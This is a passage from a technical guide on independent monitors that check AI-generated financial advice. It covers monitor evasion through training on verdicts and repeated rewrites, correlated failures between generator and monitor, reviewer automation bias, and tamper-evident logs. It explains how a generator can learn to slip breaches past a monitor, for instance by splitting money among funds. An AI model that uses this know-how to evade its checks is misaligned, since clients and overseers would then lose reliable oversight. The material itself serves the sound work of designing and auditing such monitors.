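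An advice team will want to use the monitor's verdicts to improve the generator. It might reward the generator during training for each draft that passes, or adjust the prompt until there are fewer flags. Both methods teach the generator to avoid what the monitor detects, which can leave breaches that the monitor misses.

Suppose that, in the running example, training removes nine-tenths of breaches like the 163 the monitor caught but none like the 37 it missed. The next month, the generator would produce about 16 breaches that the monitor would catch and 37 that it would miss. Flagged drafts would fall from 457 to about 314, and the advice team could truthfully report that breaches were down by almost three-quarters. But clients would receive as many non-compliant suggestions as before, and the monitor's miss rate on this generator's breaches would have risen from 18.5% to 70%.

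The outcome could also be worse, because a generator whose drafts keep failing a concentration limit may learn to split the same money among several share funds, which is no more suitable. If a fifth of the 163 breaches reappeared in forms the monitor could not detect, escapes would rise from 37 to about 70.

It is safer to train the generator on examples that specialists have labelled without seeing the monitor's verdicts. Labelling 2,000 examples at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours. The advice team still needs to know what is going wrong, so the firm can give it breaches that a person has confirmed and the rule each one broke, but not the monitor's scores or threshold. Even this information reveals something about what the monitor detects, so the firm can also run a second monitor on a sample of released suggestions and never share its verdicts with the advice team. If the second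 monitor finds more and more breaches that the first one passed, the generator has probably adapted to the first.

### Rewriting drafts until one passes

Many systems send a flagged draft back to the generator, which rewrites and resubmits it. This is useful when the generator corrects the fault, but if the breach remains, the monitor could miss it each time it checks a new draft.

Suppose three drafts are all breaches, and the monitor misses each one independently with probability 18.5%. The chance that it catches all three is 0.815 × 0.815 × 0.815 = 0.54, so the chance that at least one gets through is 46%.

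| Drafts allowed | Chance of release if the miss rate is 5% | Chance of release if the miss rate is 18.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 46% |
| 5 | 23% | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 87% |

The result depends on assuming that the monitor's misses are independent. If the monitor responds the same way to every version of a breach, the chance that at least one of three drafts gets through stays at 18.5%. If its misses never coincide, each draft adds 18.5% and the chance is 55.5%. A generator that substantially rewords its draft each time probably brings the system closer to independence.

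Most generators will correct some of their errors, which reduces but does not remove the risk. If half of all rewrites fix the breach and the system allows three drafts, about 29% of the original breaches still lead to a non-compliant suggestion. The firm in the running example would have about 58 escapes a month instead of 37. Writing several drafts at once and sending whichever one passes carries the same risk.

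The simplest remedy is to allow one rewrite and then refer the case to a person, though this gives reviewers more work. The gate should count attempts by client and subject, because a client who rephrases a question also gives the generator another try. A firm that wants to keep three attempts could instead make the monitor stricter. To hold the overall chance at 18.5%, the miss rate on each draft would have to fall to about 6.6%, and the lower threshold this requires would raise more false alarms.

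The monitor could also state what was wrong with the original draft, such as too much money in shares, and ordinary code could confirm that the new draft fixes it. This works for faults that code can measure. For the choice of funds and amounts, the monitor can list the acceptable options before the generator starts writing. A draft that recommends anything not on the list then can't be released, however many times the generator tries.

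### Who runs and pays for the monitor

IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has a standard for separating the people who check software from those who build it. The 2004 edition of this standard, numbered 1012, distinguished technical, managerial and financial independence (IEEE, 2005). The standard remains in use, and IEEE (2025) published the latest edition in August 2025. Its terms suit the team that runs a monitor, although it was not written for software that checks advice.

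Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they first test it for faults that could hide errors in the product. In an advice firm, this would apply to the database of client records or the speech-recognition program.

Managerial independence means a separate organisation is responsible for the checks and decides what to examine, how and when. It reports its findings to the developers and management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the budget for the checks, so that nobody can divert the money when a project runs late.

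IEEE rates five ways of organising the checks. The table adds a rough equivalent from an advice firm to each.

| Form | Possible equivalent in advice | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | The board hires an outside company to run the monitor | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A lead contractor builds the generator and oversees another company that runs the monitor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
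| Integrated | An outside company that the board pays works beside the advice engineers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The company that builds the generator has a separate team for the monitor | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Members of the advice team who did not build the generator run the monitor | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Even the classical form does not establish failure independence. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three of the standard's conditions and still license the same model, and so share its blind spots.

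A monitor that reports to someone outside the advice team may still lack independence if that team funds its work. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office that reported to the director of its space centre rather than to the Shuttle programme. But the programme provided part of the money for the office's checks, so the office was not financially independent. A compliance department is in the same position if the head of advice pays for the monitor's servers. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software handbook, now states that independent checking is funded and managed separately from the project. If a project meets the criteria for these checks but NASA cannot fund them, the project must pay for them itself or obtain a waiver.

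The monitor's budget has to cover computing as well as staff. If the number of suggestions doubles and the monitor's capacity does not, some checks will time out. A firm could set the monitor's capacity as a fixed share of the generator's volume in its busiest hour and charge the cost to the advice business, while leaving the monitor's owner in control of the spending.

The staff who run the monitor should not report to the head of advice or earn more when sales rise. The rules on compliance staff already require this at many firms. The team should not earn bonuses for the number of flags either, because that would encourage false alarms. It makes more sense to judge the team by how well the monitor separates breaches from compliant drafts in cases written by someone outside the team.

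Separation slows monitoring. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further its checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took. A monitor team that knows nothing about a new pension product may flag every mention of it for a week. The advice team should therefore tell the monitor's owner about planned changes early, but should have no right to approve how the owner responds.

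The evidence that independent checkers find more errors comes mainly from organisations that use them. NASA reports that its independent checkers found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well after both had entered service, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on them. This is encouraging, but it is not a controlled comparison.

### One supplier for both components

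Azure OpenAI provided both the models that wrote the answers and the filter that checked them. Buying both from one company is convenient but resembles the internal form in the table. According to the National Academies' study, from the customer's point of view, that arrangement loses true managerial and financial independence.

The safest response is to buy the monitor from a different supplier, though this requires a second contract. A firm that keeps one supplier for both components can still control the rule text, the threshold and the gate. Its contract should require notice before any change to the monitor and forbid the supplier from updating both components on the same day, so that the firm can test each change separately. The firm should also run its own seeded cases without showing them to the supplier. It will have more bargaining power if its gate can work with another company's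 monitor.

### Reviewers who see the verdict first

A person who reviews flagged drafts may simply agree with the machine. Ghanem cites experiments in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. He also cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people who monitor reliable automation become less vigilant. This happened to experts as well as novices, and training did little to prevent it, but vigilance recovered when the automation's reliability varied.

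In other research that Ghanem cites, Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on the machine's answer when they had to form a judgement before seeing it. None of these studies concerned financial advice, and Ghanem offers as an untested hypothesis that reviewers miss more of the machine's errors when they see its verdict first. The evidence is still strong enough to justify the easy precaution of having reviewers record their own verdict before the software reveals the monitor's.

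If reviewers see only flagged drafts, they know the monitor's verdict on every case even when it is hidden. The firm should mix in some drafts that the monitor passed, but only a few, because a random sample of released drafts contains very few missed breaches. Including some seeded cases among them would also show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

The share of flags that reviewers overturn provides another test. About 64% of the flags in the running example are false alarms, so careful reviewers should overturn roughly that share. Reviewers who uphold nearly every flag are probably copying the monitor, while those who overturn nearly every flag may have stopped taking it seriously, which is a danger when most flags are wrong.

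### What a small firm can do instead

A firm of five people cannot set up a separate department, but it can give a few important powers to someone outside the firm. A compliance consultant could hold the only password for loosening the monitor's threshold or disabling the gate, while the founder keeps the power to stop all advice immediately. If waiting for the consultant is impractical, the software could delay every loosening by a week and notify the consultant right away.

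The firm can also reduce what needs checking. A founder who offers only ten funds can ask a specialist to approve in advance which funds suit each type of client. The gate then needs only simple code to enforce that list, and a new generator cannot add to it. Clients get less choice, and those who don't fit any type need a human adviser.

The National Academies' study describes concentrating independent checks on the functions that matter most for safety when money is short. For a small adviser, these might be pension transfers and borrowing to invest. The outside specialist could write seeded cases for these alone and run them every quarter, and the founder could handle routine fee questions with less scrutiny. A NASA safety advisory panel recommended that a named person accept and document the risk when a project goes without independent checking. A founder can do the same for the checks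 the firm leaves out.

The founder usually still owns the cloud account that everything runs on, so he or she can remove the lock, the delay and the notice to the consultant. A daily automatic message to the consultant, confirming that the gate is running with the agreed settings, would at least make their removal hard to hide, because the message would stop or change.

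## Testing whether the generator and the monitor fail together

A monitor with its own team, budget and records may still miss the generator's breaches more often than breaches from other sources. In the running example, the monitor missed 37 breaches, although its results on seeded cases had suggested it would miss 10. The gap has a fairly simple mathematical explanation, and a firm can test for its causes.

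### Deriving the escape rate

Let *x* be a case, consisting of a client, her records and her question. Some cases are harder than others, so the generator's chance of writing a breach, *b*(*x*), varies from case to case. Let *t*(*x*) be the chance that the monitor misses a breach in case *x* if there is one.

If the two errors have no further connection within a case, the chance of an escape in that case is *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*). Writing E for the average over all the firm's cases,

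escape rate = E[*b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*)].

The firm's forecast of 10 escapes instead multiplied the average breach rate by the average miss rate (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). But the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. The difference is, by definition, the covariance of *b* and *t*, so

escape rate = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The covariance is positive if the generator and the monitor tend to do badly in the same cases, and negative if each tends to do badly where the other does well. Ghanem uses the equation in this form for AI models that write and check software.

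### Where the 37 escapes came from

In the running example, 9,000 of the 10,000 cases are easy, such as that of a young saver with one account and a simple goal. The other 1,000 are hard, such as that of the 61-year-old whose stated taste for risk conflicts with her circumstances.

| Cases | Number | Breach rate | Breaches | Miss rate | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 2% | 1.8 |
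| Hard | 1,000 | 11% | 110 | 32% | 35.2 |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 5% (average over cases) | 37 |

Hard cases make up a tenth of the total but produce 110 of the 200 breaches, and the monitor performs worst on them. The monitor missed only 5% of the seeded cases because the specialists wrote nine easy ones for every hard one.

With two groups, the covariance is the product of the groups' shares, the difference in their breach rates and the difference in their miss rates:

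0.9 × 0.1 × (0.11 − 0.01) × (0.32 − 0.02) = 0.0027.

Over 10,000 cases, this adds 27 escapes to the 10 that the firm expected.

Within each group, the monitor's errors are independent of the generator's. The calculation does not assume a shared base model or a shared client summary, so 37 breaches would still have escaped even if two companies with no contact and no common supplier had built the components.

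A monitor that is strong where the generator is weak would catch more breaches than an independent one. If it missed 5.5% of breaches in easy cases and 0.5% in hard ones, its average would still be 5%, but only five or six breaches would escape. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* makes the same point about programs that back each other up, which are more reliable together when their failures have a negative covariance than when they fail independently. Coded rules may come close to this pattern where a case is hard for a language model only because it involves arithmetic.

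### Why separate work does not guarantee separate failures

The theory behind this comes from research on redundant software, in which engineers write several programs separately to one specification and combine their outputs by majority vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this would usually improve reliability less than duplicate hardware does, though engineers had hoped for equal gains.

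For each possible input, some proportion of programmers would write a program that fails on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is the square of this proportion. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure equals what it would be if the programs failed independently, plus the variance of the proportion. This variance is positive unless every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

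Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The difference arises because both coins depend on the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

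Even reliable programs can fail together. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designer wants a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but it takes 17 because the example assumes that some inputs are harder than others. On inputs where most programmers go wrong, adding programs can make the majority vote less reliable. The same would apply to a panel of monitors. If each one independently misses 60% of some very hard type of breach, a majority vote of three misses about 65%.

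Eckhardt and Lee studied components that do the same job, so they could use one measure of difficulty for both. A generator and a monitor do different jobs, and different cases may be hard for each, so the equation for their joint failure contains a covariance instead of a variance. As Ghanem notes, the covariance still cannot be negative if *b* and *t* both rise with the same underlying difficulty.

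### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson report the original missile-launch experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Ron and colleagues later repeated it with coding agents. In the original, students at two American universities wrote programs to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. They also required each program to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

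All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study, supplied the correct answers.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations more than expected. A difference of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

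Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities.

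Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of combining programs in this way, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's problem was small, its programmers were students on a class project, its testing was inadequate and its development process was too casual. Their own studies, which used a stricter process, had found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that their critics had tested for joint failures. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which one of the critics had worked on and which reached the same conclusion as theirs.

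The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. It doesn't establish how large the effect is in other programs, and Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not extend to them. They claimed only that combining programs may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) extend the question to software that monitors another program. For them, too, the main issue is how likely the monitor is to fail at the same time as the program it monitors.

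### The coincident-failure ratio

The coincident-failure ratio is the monitor's miss rate on the generator's own breaches divided by its miss rate on seeded cases. In the running example, it is 18.5% / 5% = 3.7. Dividing the observed escape rate by the rate predicted under independence gives the same result (0.0037 / 0.001 = 3.7). If the generator and monitor fail independently, the ratio should be 1. A higher ratio means the monitor does worse on this generator's breaches than on the seeded ones, and a lower ratio means it does better.

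Ghanem proposes the ratio in a 2026 preprint that explains how to measure it but reports no experiment. He hypothesizes that the ratio will exceed 1 when a model checks the work of another model with the same origins, and that it will be highest for errors of meaning. In advice, an error of meaning might be recommending an unsuitable fund, rather than omitting a warning.

To measure the ratio, a firm first collects the generator's drafts before the gate acts on them, including those the gate later blocks. It should use the first draft in each case, because a rewrite may already reflect the monitor's objections. It also records which versions of the model, prompt and documents produced each draft.

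Specialists then use the client's original records to label each draft as compliant or as a particular type of breach. They must not see the monitor's verdict. If seeing it persuaded them to label 18 of the 37 missed breaches as compliant, the firm would count 19 misses among 182 breaches, and the ratio would appear to be 2.1.

Other specialists write the seeded cases. They should use the firm's usual format and also write some compliant suggestions, as Ghanem recommends. Without these, every suggestion in human prose would be a breach, and a monitor could do well by recognising the style. The compliant suggestions also help identify a monitor that flags everything, which would be useless despite having a miss rate of zero.

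The people who wrote the monitor's rules should not write the seeded cases. Even outsiders may not think of the right cases. Knight and Leveson point out that the mistakes programmers commonly make are probably also common among people who write tests. They cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

The firm then mixes the generator's drafts with the seeded cases and runs the monitor on them with the same settings, sources and time limits as in live use. It counts timeouts and other cases without a verdict separately from misjudgements.

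Ghanem advises calculating the ratio for each type of breach, because a monitor may be independent of a generator on one type but not another. The running example might break down by type as follows.

| Type of breach | Missed, generator's own | Missed, seeded | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing disclosure | 3 of 60 | 6 of 120 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| Broken limit | 14 of 60 | 6 of 120 | 4.7 | 1.9 to 11.5 |
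| Unsuitable advice | 20 of 80 | 8 of 160 | 5.0 | 2.3 to 10.9 |
| All | 37 of 200 | 20 of 400 | 3.7 | 2.2 to 6.2 |

The intervals allow for chance in which breaches happened to turn up. For the whole test, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√(1/37 − 1/200 + 1/20 − 1/400) = 0.264.

Dividing and multiplying 3.7 by *e* to the power 1.96 × 0.264, or about 1.68, gives 2.2 and 6.2. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the overall result. The ratio of 1.0 for disclosures offers little reassurance, because with so few misses the true value could be almost 4.

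### Matching the difficulty of the seeded cases

The firm cannot tell from the ratio of 3.7 why the monitor misses so many of the generator's breaches, because it compared the monitor's results on a difficult set of breaches with its results on an easy set. Of the generator's 200 breaches, 110 (55%) are in hard cases, compared with 10% of the seeded breaches.

It can correct for this by having the specialists write a second set of seeded cases, 55% of them hard. The monitor should miss

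0.45 × 0.02 + 0.55 × 0.32 = 18.5%

of these, which is the same as its miss rate on the generator's own breaches. The ratio falls to 1, although neither component has changed.

The matched test gives no sign that the monitor is more likely to miss a breach because this generator wrote it, although the earlier ratio of 3.7 suggested that the monitor lacks failure independence. The monitor would do equally badly on breaches of the same difficulty from any source. Clients are no better off, because it still misses 37 breaches. Reporting only the matched ratio could make this monitor sound much better than it is, so firms should publish both ratios and the miss rates used to calculate them.

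The ratio also improves if the monitor gets worse at catching seeded cases. A monitor that missed 18.5% of the original seeded cases, which were mostly easy, would also have a ratio of 1, with the same 37 escapes. Nobody should therefore set a target for the ratio alone.

Matching can also hide dependence if the firm defines difficulty badly. Suppose the generator and the monitor share a base model that learned an outdated pension allowance. If the firm calls pension cases hard because the generator keeps getting them wrong, and then fills the seeded set with breaches that use the old allowance, the monitor will miss the seeded breaches about as often as the generator's own, and the ratio will be close to 1. The firm should instead define difficulty before anyone sees the results, using facts about the case such as conflicting goals or the number of accounts.

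### Testing two generators against two monitors

Matching depends on someone's judgement of which cases are hard. A crossed test relies much less on that judgement. It runs two generators on the same cases and has two monitors check the breaches of both. If generator A's breaches are hard to detect, both monitors should do badly on them. If only monitor 1 does badly, and only on A's breaches, the cause is probably something particular to that pair.

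The table gives two possible results, with 200 breaches from each generator. In both, monitor 1 misses the familiar 37 of generator A's breaches.

| Possible result | Breaches from | Missed by monitor 1 | Missed by monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | Generator A | 37 | 36 |
| | Generator B | 12 | 12 |
| Dependence in one pair | Generator A | 37 | 12 |
| | Generator B | 12 | 12 |

To summarise such a table, the firm divides monitor 1's misses by monitor 2's for each generator, then divides A's ratio by B's. With shared difficulty, the result is (37/36) / (12/12) = 1.03. Generator A's breaches are about three times as hard to catch as B's, but they are equally hard for both monitors. With dependence in one pair, the result is (37/12) / (12/12) = 3.1, so monitor 1 misses about three times as many of A's breaches as expected from the other results.

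The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is dependence in one pair, replacing monitor 1 with monitor 2 would cut escapes from 37 to 12. If the cause is shared difficulty, the same change would cut escapes by only one, and the firm would do better to collect more evidence about hard cases or refer them to a person.

A crossed test does not identify the source of the dependence. Generator A and monitor 1 might share a base model, or monitor 1 might be weak on a type of product that only generator A gets wrong. Ghanem's proposed protocol would help because it uses the same test cases to compare pairs with the same origins, pairs from different suppliers, and pairs in which the monitor is not a learned model.

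The test also requires a lot of labelling. Even the clear result of 3.1 has a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 8, if we treat the four counts as separate samples. Finding 200 breaches from each of two generators could mean labelling 20,000 drafts, which would take more than 3,300 hours at ten minutes each. Restricting the test to 1,000 hard cases would cut this to 2,000 drafts and 333 hours, and at the running example's rate, each generator would still produce about 110 breaches.

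### Comparison with Goel and colleagues' measure

Goel and colleagues measure something slightly different, namely how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Their measure requires both models to do the same task, so a firm using it here would have the generator's model judge the same labelled suggestions as the monitor and then compare their verdicts.

Comparing the generator's judgements with the monitor's doesn't require any breaches from the generator, so a firm can use this test to choose between monitors before launch. But the level of agreement may not predict how well the monitor catches breaches in what the generator writes, because a generator may recognise a breach when asked about it and still commit it.

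The measure adjusts for each model's average accuracy but not for the difficulty of individual cases. Take two judges that each miss 2% of easy seeded breaches and 32% of hard ones, with no other connection between them. On the original seeded mix, they agree on 92.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% expected by chance. Their similarity is (0.921 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.17, although two unrelated models should score 0. A firm that uses this measure therefore needs to calculate it separately for easy and hard cases.

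### How many cases to review

Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 of the 9,543 suggestions that the monitor passed would take about 167 hours and find about 4 of the 37 missed breaches. Scaling up from 4 gives an estimate of 38 missed breaches in total, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 100. The monitor's miss rate on the generator's breaches could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 38%.

The firm can do much better by concentrating its review on hard cases. If false alarms are equally common in both groups, the monitor passes about 900 of the 1,000 hard drafts, and reviewing all of those would find about 35 of the 37. The firm still needs to review a smaller random sample of easy drafts, in case it has misjudged which ones are easy. When estimating the total, it has to give each breach in that sample more weight to account for the easy drafts that nobody read.

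Another shortcut is to have a second monitor screen the suggestions that the first monitor passed and send only the suspicious ones to specialists. This saves a lot of reading but finds only the problems the second monitor can detect. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues) shows that the value of combining techniques depends on how good each one is and on the dependence between them. If the second monitor misses the same problems as the first, the screening will make the first look better than it is.

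Adding seeded cases is an easy way to narrow the interval around the ratio, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 seeded misses. With 1,600 seeded cases and 80 misses, the interval would shrink from 2.2–6.2 to 2.6–5.3.

The extra cases have to differ in substance. If the specialists produce 400 cases by changing the names and amounts in 20 templates, all 20 misses could come from a single template, and the firm would have learned about only one weakness. How much a small change matters is hard to predict. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had caused programs from Knight and Leveson's study to fail. Depending on the fault, the program failed again from 0% to 99% of the time.

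Showing that an escape rate is very low requires a long run without an escape. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident of a failure rate no higher than 1 in 1,000, a tester must see about 4,600 uses in a row without a failure. An advice firm making this claim about its released suggestions would need specialists to read about 4,600 of them and find no breaches, but in the running example they would find about 18.

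### Disputed labels

Specialists will disagree about some suggestions, particularly on suitability. If they dispute 20 of the 200 breaches, and the monitor passed 12 of those, leaving out all 20 gives 25 misses among 180 breaches and lowers the ratio from 3.7 to 2.8. They may also dispute 30 suggestions that the firm counted as compliant, of which the monitor passed 25. Counting all 30 as breaches, along with the original 200, gives 62 misses among 230 and a ratio of 5.4. The firm should report the range from 2.8 to 5.4, because discarding every disputed case would remove many of the hardest ones.

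Simple labelling mistakes can distort the results more than honest disagreement does. If reviewers wrongly mark just 0.5% of the 9,800 compliant suggestions as breaches, they add 49 false breaches. The monitor will have correctly passed about 48 of these, but each will count as a miss. The apparent miss rate rises to 34% and the ratio to 6.8.

A second specialist should therefore check every suggestion that the first marks as a breach. Checking only the marked suggestions that the monitor passed would be quicker but unfair, because it would remove labelling errors that count against the monitor and leave those that count in its favour.

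Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, especially if they all learned the rules from the same faulty manual. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's 28th program could not have revealed a fault it shared with the other 27, though they thought such a fault very unlikely and noted that it would only have strengthened their conclusion. A shared error in an advice firm's labels is more worrying because it would make the monitor look better than it is.

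### Leaked test cases

Ghanem warns that anyone who learns the test cases can tune a system to pass them, and recommends keeping the cases confidential and replacing them regularly. If the monitor's developers trained it on 200 of the 400 seeded cases, it might catch all of those and miss 10 of the other 200. Its miss rate on seeded cases would halve to 2.5%, even though it was no better at catching real breaches. The coincident-failure ratio would double to 7.4, so a sudden rise in the ratio can be a sign that test cases have leaked.

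A more direct check is to keep some cases in reserve. If the monitor misses 1% of the old cases and 5% of reserved cases of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the old ones. Every seeded case the firm sends to a supplier's model passes through the supplier's computers, so the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping the cases or training on them.

### Retesting after an update

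The ratio describes a pair of components, so Ghanem recommends measuring it again whenever the firm changes the model, supplier or fine-tuning of either one. Similarly, Littlewood and colleagues note that repairing software can introduce a new fault, so the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests it has passed since the repair.

The work this takes depends on which component changed. If only the monitor changed, the firm can run the new version on the 200 labelled breaches and 400 seeded cases it already has, which may take only an hour. If the generator changed, specialists have to label a new set of its drafts. Until they have labelled enough hard cases to estimate the ratio, the firm could have a person review each of the new generator's suggestions before releasing it.

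Suppliers sometimes update a model without notice. A firm can watch for this by running 100 seeded cases every night. A monitor with a 5% miss rate should miss about five of them. It would miss 12 or more by chance on fewer than one night in 100, so a result that high would justify repeating the whole test.

Test results can go out of date when the clients change, even if the software stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues stress that the results predict reliability only for the mix of cases in the test. If the share of hard cases doubled to 20% after a market crash, 72 breaches in every 10,000 suggestions would escape instead of 37. The ratio, measured on seeded cases with the new mix, would fall from 3.7 to 3. The firm should track the share of hard cases each month and recalculate the expected number of escapes when that share changes.

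## Keeping a log that shows what was checked

A client may complain two years after a fund was suggested to her that it was unsuitable, and the firm may reply that its monitor checked the suggestion. By then the firm will probably have changed the monitor's prompt and rules, and perhaps its supplier. An outsider can test the reply only against what the firm recorded at the time, so the record needs enough detail to reconstruct the check. The outsider also needs some reason to believe that nobody has altered the record since.

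### What an entry should contain

The table shows an invented entry for a client who had just inherited £200,000. The monitor flagged a suggestion to invest in a share fund because the client's file did not yet include the inheritance, and a reviewer released the suggestion after seeing proof of the money.

| Field | Sample entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 2026-09-04382 | The client's app |
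| Suggestion | Full text, fingerprint 7c1e90ab… | Generator |
| Generator's inputs | Client summary, transcript to 10:41, two fund brochures | Generator |
| Generator's version | Supplier's model name and release date, prompt 41 | Generator |
| Monitor's inputs | Questionnaire signed 3 March, account record at 10:41, product register 212 | Monitor |
| Monitor's version | Supplier's model name and release date, prompt 18 | Monitor |
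| Rules | Suitability rules 9.3 | Monitor |
| Threshold | Flag above a 5% chance of a breach | Monitor |
| Verdict | Breach, estimated chance 31%: savings too small to absorb a loss | Monitor |
| Release decision | Held and referred to a person | Gate |
| Override | Reviewer 7 judged the draft compliant before seeing the verdict, then released it | Reviewer |
| Reason for override | Solicitor's letter of 9 September confirms the inheritance | Reviewer |
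| Delivered text | Fingerprint 7c1e90ab… | Delivery service |
| Times | Draft 10:41:12, verdict 10:41:19, override 14:03:50, delivery 14:05:33 | Each component |

Each log entry needs the threshold as well as the estimated chance, since the verdict depends on both. It also needs a dated copy of the inputs, or a link to one, because a note that the monitor read the account record is of little use once the balance has changed. The monitor's stated reason deserves less trust than the other fields, since a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its verdict.

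The reviewer's reason is the part firms are most likely to leave out of a log entry. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, times and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Without the solicitor's letter in the sample entry, an examiner could not tell whether the reviewer had considered the release carefully or was hurrying through a queue.

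The log should also cover drafts that never reached a client. In the running example, 163 of the 200 breaches were drafts that the monitor caught. A firm that deleted them could still count the 37 breaches the monitor missed, but it could no longer calculate the monitor's miss rate.

### Separate records from the generator, the monitor and the delivery service

Having the generator's platform write the whole log is the simplest arrangement, since the platform already handles every draft and receives every verdict. The advice team, which runs the platform, would then be supplying the evidence about the check on its own work. A single fault in the platform could also affect both a suggestion and its record.

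It is safer for each component to write its own entries. In the month when the monitor timed out, 50 of the 10,000 suggestions went out unchecked. Suppose reviewers released or corrected every flagged draft, so that every case ended in a delivery. The delivery service would then have recorded 10,000 deliveries and the monitor 9,950 verdicts. Neither set of entries would show a problem alone, but comparing them would reveal the 50 suggestions without a verdict. If the platform had instead marked every released draft as "checked", the log would have hidden them.

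The firm should match individual entries by case number and fingerprint rather than just compare totals. If the monitor had also rechecked 50 other drafts after rewrites, it would have recorded 10,000 verdicts and the totals would have agreed.

| Generator's record | Monitor's record | Delivery record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Entry | Entry | The monitor checked the suggestion, if the fingerprints match |
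| Entry | None | Entry | The suggestion went out unchecked |
| None | None | Entry | The text came from elsewhere, such as a store of old answers |
| Entry | Entry | None | The gate held the draft, or the delivery record is incomplete |
| Entry | None | None | The monitor timed out and the gate held the draft |
| None | Entry | Entry | The generator's record is incomplete |

When a reviewer corrects a draft, its fingerprint changes, so the reviewer's log entry has to include both the old and new fingerprints. Otherwise every corrected draft would look unchecked.

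Comparing the records works only if none is a copy of another. The app should assign the case number, because a generator that reused a number could make two suggestions look like one. Each component should be able to add entries to the store but not change or delete them. The monitor's owner should not control the store, because a log full of misses reflects badly on the monitor. Internal audit is a better choice, or an outside company if the firm is small.

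Some advice does not appear in any of the three records. If an adviser reads a draft aloud over the telephone before the monitor has checked it, only the call recording will show that this happened.

### Hashes, chains and trees

Separate records are much less useful if someone can edit all of them afterwards. Several cryptographic techniques make such editing detectable, and each adds something to the one before.

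The basic tool is a hash, the fingerprint that the delivery service already uses. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. An auditor who holds an entry's hash can easily detect a later change to the entry. But if the hash is stored only beside the entry, someone who edits the entry can also replace the hash.

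In a chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1),

where H is the hashing method. Changing entry 4,000 in a log of 10,000 changes that entry's hash and the 6,000 that follow, so an auditor who holds only the last hash can detect the change. The same is true if someone removes an entry or inserts a false one. The drawback is the work of checking. To confirm one old entry, the auditor may have to recalculate every later hash in the chain.

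A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single top hash remains. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling use such a tree for a public log of the certificates used to verify websites' identities. They say it is essentially Crosby and Wallach's "history tree", except that it handles incomplete trees differently. Their standard is experimental and covers only website certificates, but they note that the mechanism could log any kind of data.

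One of their examples has seven entries. To prove that the fourth is in the log, the firm gives the auditor that entry and three hashes. The auditor then

1. hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with the hash of the third;
2. combines that with the joint hash of the first two entries;
3. combines that with the joint hash of the last three, and compares the result with the top hash.

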